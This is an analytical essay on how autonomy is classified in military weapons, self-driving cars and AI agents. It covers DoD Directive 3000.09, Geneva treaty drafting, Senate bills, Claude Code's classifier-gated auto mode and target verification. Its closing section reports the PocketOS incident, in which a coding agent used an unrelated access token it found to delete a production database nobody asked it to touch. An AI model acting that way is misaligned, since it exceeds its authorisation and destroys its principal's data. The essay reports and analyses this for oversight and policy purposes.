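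Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, is the clearest of the four cases. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The quadcopters could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon do all of this as long as an operator decides which targets or specific target groups to attack. The drones were therefore semi-autonomous both in what they were permitted to do and in what they reportedly did. An assessor applying the word "can" would also need to find out whether the same software could have chosen aircraft without the operators, which remains unclear.

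### Cars and the maker's design intent

Regulators of self-driving cars have had to choose between these senses in public, and companies have contested the result. Their main reference is SAE J3016, the current version of which is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated system performs the complete driving task. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no such human within set conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere.

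Under SAE J3016, a feature's level depends on what the maker designs the feature to be. The standard's phrase for this is "production design intent", as quoted by stopcrazypp, a user defending Tesla on the Tesla Motors Club forum. The same passage warns against classing a Level 4 design as Level 2 simply because a test driver supervises it during trials. US federal guidance in September 2016 left manufacturers to determine their own levels. The road safety agency, NHTSA, would review the result and tell a manufacturer if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

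A manufacturer's statement can therefore determine how a system is classified. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, what marks a system as Level 2 is the maker's claim that the person supervising it has to keep it safe. Regulators could treat a car as Level 2 even if nobody watching it on the road could tell it from a Level 4 robotaxi.

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it to stop. Uber replied that its cars were not autonomous in the legal sense because a person had to monitor them constantly, Fortune (2016) reported. The state's definition covered vehicles that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars and Uber withdrew them from the city, according to The Christian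 Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. The following March, Uber said it would apply for the permit, as Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017) reported. The DMV prevailed by revoking the registrations, and no court ruled on Uber's reading of the definition.

Tesla made a similar argument and had more success. In a letter to the DMV reported by CarBuzz, it wrote that City Streets, a feature that drives on urban roads under the driver's supervision, was not "autonomous under the DMV's definition". It listed things the feature could not handle, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. In a December 2020 letter quoted by The Deep Dive, Tesla also promised that the final release would still be Level 2.

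Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling the public that the cars would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021. California DMV officials asked Tesla about this in a call that March, according to a memo the agency released (California DMV, 2021). CJ Moore of Tesla answered that Musk's tweet did not match engineering reality and that the cars were at Level 2. To move higher, they would need to drive roughly one or two million miles for each time a driver had to step in. The pilot then had 824 cars, 71 of them with drivers from outside the company. In April the DMV wrote back, noting that Tesla had described the cars as Level 2 "notwithstanding other public messaging" and had committed to seek permits for anything at Level 3 or above.

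Design intent would explain why the two companies fared differently. Uber was testing an early version of a car meant to drive itself, while Tesla told the DMV that its finished product would always need a supervisor. But Tesla had made two incompatible statements about its plans for the technology, and the DMV accepted the one that kept the cars outside its rules. Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) reports that the department was reconsidering that decision in January 2022. If it had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to report every crash on public roads, including those under manual control, and the reports would have become public.

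The DMV separately filed two complaints alleging that Tesla's advertising claims for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were "untrue or misleading". Tesla answered that the DMV had known about the brand names and taken no action, InsideEVs reported. In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding against Tesla, and in February 2026 it announced that the company had changed its marketing in time to avoid a suspension. The cars stayed at Level 2 throughout, because that classification rests on what Tesla tells the regulator rather than on what it tells customers.

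California has since rewritten the definition. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5, so evidence of either capability or intent may be enough. Having a person on board to monitor a test vehicle does not change its class, so Uber's argument would now fail. The new text also drops the earlier express exclusion of driver-assistance systems that need constant control or active monitoring.

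To decide a vehicle's level, the department can now also rely on "any relevant information", including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media sources. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains its proposal, which included the same rule. Officials then establish design intent from several pieces of evidence, which include the maker's letter and could include a chief executive's public promises. But a carmaker that sincerely designs a product to always need supervision can still keep it at Level 2, however well it drives.

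Uber also said its cars were not ready to drive without a person monitoring them, and Tesla listed the hazards its software could not deal with. If capability means doing the job reliably, a system that performs badly falls outside the strict class for that reason, even though a car that mishandles emergency vehicles needs more supervision than one that doesn't. A rule based on capability therefore has to classify a system by whether it can take the action at all, and leave how well it does so to safety testing.

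### One agent, several settings

A user can change an agent's class with one keystroke, whereas a car's level may stay the same for years. Until August 2026 Claude Code asked by default for approval of each action, which put it at Level 1 on the Cloud Security Alliance's scale. From 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had set another default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode a separate automated classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those it labels destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval.

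Auto mode resembles the alliance's Level 3, in which an AI acts within boundaries and refers anything beyond them to a person. It remained optional at first for enterprise customers and those using Anthropic's API. So on the same day, the same product with the same model had a different default class depending on how the customer bought it.

Many users had already left the original default behind. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands through without asking. An assessor who classified Claude Code by its published default would have been wrong about a large share of its use. (How carefully the remaining users read the prompts is a separate question.)

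Experienced users often let Claude Code run without approvals, but most stretches of unattended work in Anthropic's February study were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest stretches had been growing but became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday to more narrowly defined work. If so, the product's observed autonomy fell partly because of changes in who was using it and for what.

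The agent's own pauses also affect how much it does unaided. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A list of its capabilities or a record of its settings would not show these pauses. Anthropic acknowledges that they may not come at the right moments, and some may result from product features that prompt the agent to present a plan first.

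Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile for unattended work was around 42 minutes. The size of the gap can't be calculated from these two figures, because METR measured how long the task would take a human and Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. They still suggest that classifying by capability would put many sessions in a higher class than classifying by behaviour.

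*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of the index, compares many more products, with less information about each. It documents 30 agents from public information and correspondence with developers. It uses the user-role levels of Feng and colleagues, which run from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants are mostly at L1 to L3, and browser agents at L4 or L5. Agents built on business platforms are at L1 or L2 during design and often at L3 to L5 once deployed.

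HubSpot's Breeze agents have different levels of autonomy during setup and after deployment. A business user sets one up by filling in templates, and Staufer and colleagues place this setup at L1 to L3. Once a change in a customer database can trigger the agent automatically, it runs at L5. Actions require approval by default, but automatically triggered agents can work in the background without it. On six of the 30 products in the index, deployed agents can respond to an event, such as a new email, and carry out the task without human involvement.

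The design levels are easy to misread because they describe how much a person does while building the agent, not while the agent is working. A vendor who advertised a business agent as "L1 to L2" based on the design phase would be reporting that level accurately but could mislead buyers about the agent's autonomy in use. The deployment levels reflect only what developers' documents and demonstrations show the products can be set up to do, because Staufer and colleagues ran no experiments to test how the agents behave.

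A single product can also cover most of the scale. ChatGPT ranges from answering questions at L1 to acting on websites at L4 in the same interface, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have real-world consequences. Customers learn very little from one class assigned to such a product as a whole.

### Which sense is hardest to game

Declared intent is the easiest of the four to assess and the easiest to manipulate, because an official can read a company's letter in minutes and the company can write a different one just as fast. California's new rule improves on this by letting officials consider other evidence of intent, but someone then has to collect that evidence and defend the conclusion against the company's lawyers.

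A capability rule is much harder to evade by relabelling, because a new description does not change a system's code or credentials. It takes more work to apply, since assessors need access to the system and enough time to test it in varied conditions. It is also too broad. Almost any general-purpose agent with a command line can delete files unaided, so a rule based on capability alone would put a careful company's agent in the same class as a careless company's. Approval gates would not change the classification unless they removed the capability itself.

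Permission distinguishes those two companies, provided that a technical control enforces it. An auditor can inspect an agent's credentials and settings in an afternoon and attempt a forbidden action to see whether the system blocks it. The burden comes from repeating these checks, because each customer configures the product differently and can change the settings afterward. Written permissions are easier to check but much weaker, as the maintenance agent's unenforced instruction shows.

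Classification by observed behaviour is the hardest to game, because relabelling a system does not change a complete record of what it did unaided. An operator can still withhold the record or choose a month when the system did little unaided. Observation is also expensive, and a weapon in storage or an agent on its release day has no record to examine. Outsiders can establish little when the operator keeps the data, as in Libya.

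The measurement is difficult even for a developer with privileged access. Anthropic built its own system for analysing usage, but still cannot reliably link its business customers' separate requests into sessions. Privacy rules prevent its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they have a model classify it. The model estimated that 73 per cent of tool calls had a human in the loop in some way. Checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Outside assessors have less information. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents in their index offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached their limit.

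Regulators who need to classify an agent before release could base the class on the most autonomous setting that a customer can readily switch on, then check it against logs once the agent is in use. The index already does something close to the first half, since it covers the most capable version of each agent that a user could readily configure. Seven annotators recorded 45 facts about each product and had to resolve discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries. Under such a rule, a vendor could not get a lower autonomy class by shipping an agent with approvals turned on and a button to turn them off. The vendor could still hide the button and enable it privately for selected customers, and only someone with access to those customers' logs would discover this.

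## Target selection: who picks what is acted on

An engineer who tells the maintenance agent to "delete servers 14, 15 and 22" has chosen the servers, while one who tells it to "remove unused test servers" has left that choice to the agent. The American directive separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in much the same way, because an operator who picks only a kind of target leaves the weapon to find the specific target. Its drafters needed two attempts to make this clear, and some weapons are still hard to classify.

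### The 2012 and 2023 wording

In its 2012 glossary, the Department of Defense defined target selection as the "determination" that a weapon should attack a particular target or group. In the 2023 reissue, it changed this to the "identification" of a particular target or group "for engagement".

A determination is a decision. Identification can be one too, but it more often means recognising what something is, and both versions let a semi-autonomous weapon identify "potential targets". Since 2023 the same word has therefore covered both a task the machine may do and the step an operator must keep, and only the words "for engagement" distinguish them. The older wording was clearer, but the change probably matters little in practice because a semi-autonomous weapon must still leave the operator in control of "the decision to select" targets.

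The second and more important change is a definition of "specific target groups". Both versions let a semi-autonomous weapon attack such groups if an operator has selected them, but only the 2023 glossary defines the phrase. It means "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. The definition excludes a general class of targets or a specific type, such as a model of tank.

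That sentence does not appear in the original 2012 text. The department's only change in between, in 2017, was minor, so the sentence almost certainly dates from the 2023 reissue. Without it, a developer could argue that "every tank of this model in the valley" was a specific target group, which the operator had selected by entering the model. On that reading, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review, even though it found and chose each tank by itself. The 2012 text neither clearly permitted this reading nor ruled it out.

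The drafters also changed "human operator" to "operator" throughout the definitions. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the choice is still a human one despite this apparent loosening, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

The 2023 text omits one rule from the 2012 policy, which required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that a weapon that lost communications would not attack targets nobody had selected. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when its radio fails should still count as autonomous because it "can" select targets, but readers of the 2023 text have to infer this.

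### Radars, ships and scattered tanks

The Harpy drone, which attacks any radar that matches its library, is fairly easy to classify under the 2023 wording. Its crew choose a kind of radar and an area, and may not know whether any such radar is there. Because they have chosen only a type of target, the drone selects the specific radar to attack.

The American HARM missile also homes in on radar signals. Sari classifies it as non-autonomous when its crew fire it at a radar they have already identified, because the missile then only refines its aim. If the crew let the seeker choose any radar of a given type within a search area, the missile starts to resemble the Harpy.

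Homing missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. Both versions of the directive count them as semi-autonomous because of the tactics their crews use to "maximize the probability" of finding only selected targets, but neither sets a minimum probability. If the best available tactics give a 60 per cent chance that only the intended ship is in view, the crew have still maximised the probability. The United States explained in a paper for the Geneva talks, which Sari quotes, that operators generally fire such a weapon when they expect it to find the target they intend to strike.

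That expectation weakens quickly with time. A ship moving at 20 knots in an unknown direction could be anywhere within about 3.3 nautical miles of its last known position after ten minutes, and within 20 after an hour. The possible area grows with the square of the time, from about 35 square nautical miles to more than 1,250. The crew picked a particular ship in both cases, but after an hour in a busy strait the seeker may in effect be choosing among several. The directive does not define a point at which this delay makes a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous.

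Noah Tan's example of a tank formation that scatters before a drone swarm arrives raises a related problem. Suppose an operator sees ten tanks at a crossroads, selects them as a group and launches the swarm. The directive lists a particular formation of tanks as an example of a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous, and the drones may divide the ten tanks among themselves. Half an hour later, the drones find four tanks on one road, three in a wood and a dozen others of the same model nearby.

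If the operator selected those ten vehicles, the selection still holds, but the drones need a way to tell them from the others, perhaps by having tracked them since launch. If the operator selected the formation, the target no longer exists. If the operator meant any tanks near the crossroads, the selection was always a type of target within an area, much like the Harpy's. The definition requires a "discrete" group but does not cover what happens when the group breaks up.

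The swarm's class then depends on what its engineers designed it to do when it cannot find the group again. A swarm that turns back or asks the operator remains semi-autonomous. One that attacks any tank of the right model can select targets by itself, even if its developer describes it as a weapon against formations. An assessor would have to test this fallback behaviour, because the description would not reveal it.

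### The Geneva dispute over "identify"

States at the Geneva talks have argued about the same step. Sari reports that in 2018 the United Kingdom suggested that the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, detects targets using parameters set by its controller but does not select them by its own reasoning. By that standard, the Harpy would not select targets either, because people wrote its library.

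Drafts from the GGE on LAWS have since moved away from that view, most clearly in a note in the December 2025 text that human-set target parameters do not take a system out of the class. Without this note, hardly any weapon would qualify, because people always set the parameters. By June 2026 the draft also excluded systems when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets", which brings it close to the American rule.

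The wording has changed repeatedly. In 2019 the group agreed on "identification, selection or engagement". The August 2024 draft had "identify, select and engage", and the November draft had "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair removed "identify" on the grounds that selecting a target already includes identifying it, but the word returned in December.

Supporters of the shorter wording, "select and engage", worried that "identify, select and engage" would create a loophole. If a weapon must do all three unaided to count as autonomous, its developer can keep it out of the class by leaving one of them to a person, such as a soldier who approves whatever target the machine proposes. Other states regarded identification and selection as separate steps and feared that the shorter wording would blur the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons.

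At the final session, which began on 31 August 2026, delegates debated word order. The chair proposed "specific group of targets", while Bangladesh and several others preferred "group of specific targets", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Bangladesh argued that the chair's version could let a system pick out individual targets within a broader category, whereas the alternative would mean that a human had determined each one. The chair replied that "group" would then be superfluous. Mexico proposed deleting the word and referring only to "the specific target or targets".

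For the scattered tanks, the chair's version allows a human to choose the formation and let the weapon select among its tanks, while Mexico's would require a human to choose every tank.

Delegates also raised the problem of time. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of the target "degrades over time" as a system keeps operating. The chair then suggested that the people behind the attack should also determine "the moment of engagement". Singapore objected that nobody firing a missile or torpedo at a moving target can fix that moment in advance, and the United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead.

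The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. The report appears to keep the phrase "specific group of targets". In a separate United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group did not adopt proposals to base it on what the system was designed to do.

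### Selection as a series of steps

Sari argues that these drafting disputes treat selection as a single act when armed forces do it in stages. In NATO doctrine, the alliance's political council first approves the sets of targets that planners may consider. Intelligence staff find and describe candidates and check the evidence for them. Reviewers then decide which candidates forces may lawfully attack, and commanders rank those by priority. Just before the attack, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the approved target.

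On this account, an autonomous weapon takes over only some of the later steps. Even with a Harpy, people have already decided which radars are worth attacking and where to look for them. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated in any autonomous weapon.

Sari also finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the Geneva debates. The last column of the table applies them to the maintenance agent.

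| Meaning of "identify" | In a weapon | In the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is there | A sensor picks out an object from the background | The agent lists the company's servers |
| Confirm a target someone has chosen | A missile recognises the ship its crew picked | The agent finds server 14 |
| Match something to a profile | A Harpy compares a signal with its library | The agent decides that a server fits "unused test server" |
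| Build the profile in advance | Staff choose the radar signatures for the library | The engineer defines "unused" as 90 days without a login |
| Judge its legal status | Someone decides that an object is a lawful target | Someone decides that the company may delete the server |

The system picks a particular target from a class only in the third row. An agent told to delete server 14 also has to identify it, but only in the sense of finding the right machine.

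Sari would return to "select and engage", count identification as part of selection, and ask which tasks people did before activation and which they left to the system. This describes a weapon more fully than any list of verbs, but a regulator would still need to know which tasks determine its classification, since every weapon involves some human work. Under the directive, the deciding task is choosing a particular target from within a class. Sari's analysis is compatible with that, because it counts finding individual members of a human-chosen category as genuine target selection.

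### Three Senate bills and the word "or"

In June 2026 three US senators introduced bills that would put definitions of autonomous weapons into law. The Senate referred all three to its Armed Services Committee.

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, departs furthest from the directive. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention, so being able to do any one of these unaided is enough.

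A missile that steers itself to a ship a pilot has picked would be autonomous under the bill because it engages the ship without further help, even though it doesn't select the target. An armed drone that marks possible targets on a screen and waits for an operator to choose one and fire would also be autonomous under the bill, because it identifies targets unaided. The directive classes both as semi-autonomous.

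The "or" usefully prevents a developer from taking a weapon out of the class by handing one of the steps to a person. But it also makes the class so broad that a weapon's classification no longer indicates who chose the target. The class also overlaps with the bill's own semi-autonomous class, which includes weapons that handle "identifying potential targets" themselves. Some weapons already fit both of the directive's definitions, but many ordinary guided weapons would fit both of those in Schiff's bill.

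The overlap matters less than it might because the bill's design duties apply to both classes. Most of these duties cover only weapons that use AI for functions such as proposing, prioritising or engaging targets, but a rule on lost communications covers every uncrewed weapon in either class. An older missile with a simple seeker could therefore be autonomous under the definition but exempt from most of the duties. The "or" would matter much more if Congress later used this definition to ban autonomous weapons.

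Schiff's bill copies the 2023 sentence that excludes general classes of target, but another clause seems to conflict with it. If an uncrewed weapon loses communications, it must not attack targets, groups or "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has previously selected. This implies that an operator can select a general class and the weapon may then choose among its members while out of contact. The drafters may only have wanted a longer list of prohibited targets.

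U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* keeps "select and engage". It also keeps "specific target groups" but leaves out its definition, which reopens the 2012 loophole. A developer could again argue that an operator who chose a model of tank had selected a target group. The damage might be limited, since the bill requires senior approval for AI that supports lethal targeting decisions as well as for autonomous weapons.

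Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, also uses "select and engage" but has no semi-autonomous class.

| Text | Unaided functions that make a weapon autonomous | Can an operator select a whole type of target? | Missiles that lock on after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive, 2012 | Select and engage | Unclear | Semi-autonomous if tactics limit what the seeker finds |
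| Directive, 2023 | Select and engage | No | Same as 2012 |
| Schiff bill | Identify, select or engage | No, but one clause implies yes | No special rule, so autonomous because they engage unaided |
| Gillibrand bill | Select and engage | Unclear | Same as 2012 |
| Kelly bill | Select and engage | Unclear | No special rule, so the result depends on what "select" means |

### Named servers and kinds of server

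The test for an AI agent is whether a person chose the specific thing it acts on or only described the kind of thing. "Delete servers 14, 15 and 22" lists targets a person has already chosen, while "Remove unused test servers" describes a class, as a Harpy's library does. The same difference separates "pay invoice 2231" from "pay the overdue invoices". A fraudster who slips a false invoice into the company's records can profit from the second instruction if the agent mistakes the invoice for a real one, but not from the first, which covers only invoice 2231.

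Some instructions fall in between. "Delete everything in the folder old-tests" resembles selecting a tank formation, since the engineer has picked a particular group without listing its members. If a colleague moves a file into the folder before the agent starts, the group changes. The agent can handle this more easily than a drone swarm can, by recording the folder's contents when it receives the instruction and deleting only those files, because each has an identifying name or number. An instruction to delete unused test servers every night is closer to the Harpy, because some of its targets may not exist yet.

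Agents that respond to events need more care to classify. Sari points out that a mine does not choose among targets, because it reacts to whatever sets it off. Similarly, an agent that sends the same acknowledgement to every customer who writes in does not choose among them, even though its owner has specified only a class of customers and not individuals. The agent would be choosing if it decided which customers deserve a refund.

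A scale based on user roles can miss who selects the targets. Feng and colleagues' L4 covers agents that contact the user only about obstacles or actions that need sign-off. The maintenance agent can work that way, and so be at L4, whether the engineer names three servers or the agent picks them itself. An agent that asks more questions could even get a lower level while making the more important choice. It might ask the engineer whether to work tonight or tomorrow, whether to keep backups and how to format its report, and then decide alone which servers to delete. Its frequent questions would suggest L3, where the user acts as a consultant.

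Mitchell and colleagues' scale doesn't separate the two cases either, since the model writes and runs a script in both. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale can separate them. If an engineer names the servers, the engineer has made the critical decision, and the agent looks more like A.3 than A.4.

A vendor could also game the test by having the agent list 400 servers and asking the engineer to press a button that sends the list back as an instruction. The engineer would then formally have named every target. This is the civilian version of the Geneva loophole, and closing it requires some standard for what counts as a real human decision. A broad pattern presented as a list has a similar effect. "Delete servers 1 to 500" names each server, but the engineer may not know what half of them do.

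### Where the test stops helping

One instruction to an agent often leads to many actions, each with its own target. If an engineer tells an agent to delete server 14, the agent may have to detach a disk, change a network setting and cancel an access key that another server also uses. The agent, not the engineer, chose the key as a target. A semi-autonomous missile makes fewer such choices on the way to its target. For an agent, an assessor would have to ask who picked the target of each consequential action, because a single answer for the whole task could be wrong.

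The test also does not measure harm. An engineer who tells an agent to delete the customer database has selected the exact target, and the result may be far worse than if the agent had picked three test servers itself. A person can also name the wrong server, an error that has to be caught by checks before the agent acts.

Some tasks have no clear target. If a manager asks an agent to write a report on the company's energy costs, the agent creates a new document and may not change anything that already exists. It does choose which sources and figures to use, and those choices can mislead the manager. But if each source counted as a target, the word would cover every decision the agent makes. The test becomes useful again if the agent emails the report to someone or saves it over last year's version, because a particular person or file is then affected.

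Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI. Their scale distinguishes a user who plans the research from one who only reads the activity log, but the target selection test has almost nothing to classify in this task. In share trading, the target is easy to name but may matter less than other choices. An investor who tells an agent to buy shares in a particular company has selected the target, yet the agent could still lose most of the money by buying too many shares or paying too much for them.

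## Target verification: checking before acting

If an engineer tells the maintenance agent to delete server 14 but meant server 41, the agent will delete the wrong server even though a person selected the target. Because both people and machines can select the wrong target, the law of war separately requires attackers to check a target before attacking it, whatever the weapon.

### The duty in Article 57

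The duty to verify targets comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives, not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the rule is also part of customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty.

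No fixed list of checks applies to every strike, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains. Which checks are feasible depends on the time, information and equipment available. Commanders may rely on intelligence staff for information, but they still have to assess how reliable it is.

Sari divides both target selection and verification into steps in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). To verify a target, the attacker has to gather information about it, assess how reliable that information is, decide the target's legal status, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one the information describes. Sari calls the last step individuation. For example, an attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets still has to establish whether the vehicle on a sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

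### When the weapon picks the target

An operator who has chosen a particular target can finish all four tasks before launch. If the weapon will choose a target from a category, people can still decide in advance that the category is lawful, build a profile of it and set how closely an object must match it. But nobody can confirm a particular target until the weapon has found one, and by then the weapon is operating alone. Sari concludes that operators cannot complete the duty when they activate such a weapon.

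The Harpy drone confirms a radar by matching its signal to the library, and it breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The SPICE-250, a guided weapon from the Israeli company Rafael, relies more on software. It is trained before the strike to recognise a type of target, then searches its seeker's images for a match. It uses visible features as a proxy for the facts that matter legally, which leaves more room for error because a civilian lorry can look much like a military one.

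The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the opposite view of when this duty applies, because it treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins at activation. Users must therefore be satisfied when they activate the weapon that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation. The ICRC proposes strict limits on target types, duration and area, which would make this assessment more realistic.

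In the Lieber Institute article, Sari objects that there is nothing to assess at activation, because the weapon has not yet found a target. The ICRC also wants machines to handle only technical tasks and humans to make the legal determinations, but collecting sensor data and matching it to a profile are already part of the legal duty. The ICRC accepts that attackers must keep checking during an attack, when only the machine is there to do it. Taken literally, its position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, yet the ICRC recommends banning only unpredictable ones and those that target people.

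Sari shows that some checking must happen after launch, but that does not mean a machine can do it well enough. Under Sari's test, operators may delegate a task only if they can predict how the system will perform it and account for the result afterwards. The ICRC's limits would help operators meet that test, because a weapon's behaviour is easier to predict during ten minutes over open sea than during nine hours over a city.

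The same disagreement affects the Geneva talks. The June 2026 draft asked states to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari reads this as requiring a human to be answerable for the assessment, while the ICRC's approach would require a human to make it.

Designers have three ways to handle checks that must wait until after activation. The weapon can return control to a person and send them its sensor data, which is slow and defeats much of the purpose of autonomy. It can make the assessment itself, although weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or it can break off the attack whenever an issue arises that it cannot handle, which is the least technically demanding option but would mean abandoning many lawful attacks.

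### The directive's stop-or-ask rule

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing, training and procedures to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within limits of time, area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". This rule applies to every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous weapons and others that are exempt from the senior review.

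The rule works best for limits that a weapon can measure. A drone with a clock and a position fix can detect that its time limit has passed or that it has left its assigned area. Departures from the operator's intent are harder to detect. If the drone's software misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier, it reports a match, and the drone continues without requesting operator input. The directive calls such an attack an "unintended engagement". It requires developers to reduce the risk of these engagements to an acceptable level, and adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

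A company could give an agent a similar rule, requiring it to stop or ask if it cannot finish its task with the systems, credentials and budget it has been given. This would stop an agent from looking for another password, but it would not help if the agent had misread which server it was connected to.

### Why checking is separate from autonomy

A system that verifies its target acts only if the target passes a check, but verification does not measure how much the system does alone. A Harpy that compared each signal with two libraries instead of one would be more careful but just as autonomous. Likewise, a maintenance agent that looks up each server in an inventory before deleting it is more careful than one that skips the lookup, but just as autonomous if neither asks anyone first.

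If a person must confirm the target, the agent does less on its own and its class may change. The change comes from the agent having to wait for a person, so it would be the same if the person confirmed without looking.

People can also skip verification when they make the decisions themselves. On 28 February 2026, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 165 schoolgirls. Internal US investigations reported by the New York Times suggest that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that labelled the school a military objective. Staff apparently did not check it sufficiently against newer imagery. American forces used AI to process intelligence during the campaign, but its role in this strike is unclear, and the internal report attributed the strike to human error. As Völkerrechtsblog points out, journalists identified the building as a school from public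 sources, so a better check appears to have been feasible. If a human operator took the final decision, as that account suggests, the strike was "in the loop" in the usual sense, but that label does not indicate whether the target was properly checked.

An autonomy scale should not lower an agent's level because the agent double-checks its work. Otherwise, a vendor could get a lower level by adding a self-check to an agent that still deletes servers without human involvement. The self-check may still be a good reason to trust the agent with more, if someone has tested the check.

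### Four questions for an agent

A civilian agent's checks can follow four questions instead of testing for legal status in war, which is rarely relevant. The table applies these questions to the maintenance agent, whose principal is the company that owns the servers.

| Question before acting | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right object? | A unique identifier, matched to what the server is running now | A name such as "old-test-3" |
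| Is it the environment I think it is? | A label that the hosting system returns for that server | A description in the agent's instructions |
| Does it belong to my principal? | An ownership record | The fact that the agent can reach it |
| Am I authorised to do this to it? | An instruction or policy that covers this action | A password that works |

Instructions are weak evidence about the environment because people get them wrong. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. An agent that relied on the instructions alone would have treated real systems as part of the exercise.

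An agent may also need to check what else depends on its target. For military cyber operations, *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, recommends considering how military and civilian networks connect and what secondary effects an attack could have. Even if Server 14 is the right server to delete, the company may lose a service that relies on the same access key.

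### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also dates the deletion to 24 April.

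The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before release, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. Railway's programming interface carried out the command without requiring confirmation, and the production data was gone within seconds.

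Crane at first believed the recent backups were gone too, and restored a three-month-old copy. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since made deletions through that interface reversible for 48 hours.

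The volume belonged to PocketOS, so an ownership check would have passed. The environment check could have prevented the loss, because the agent was working in staging and the volume held production data. The agent also lacked authorisation, because although the token worked, nobody had asked it to delete anything. Under a stop-or-ask rule, the agent should have stopped when the credentials did not match, instead of looking for others.

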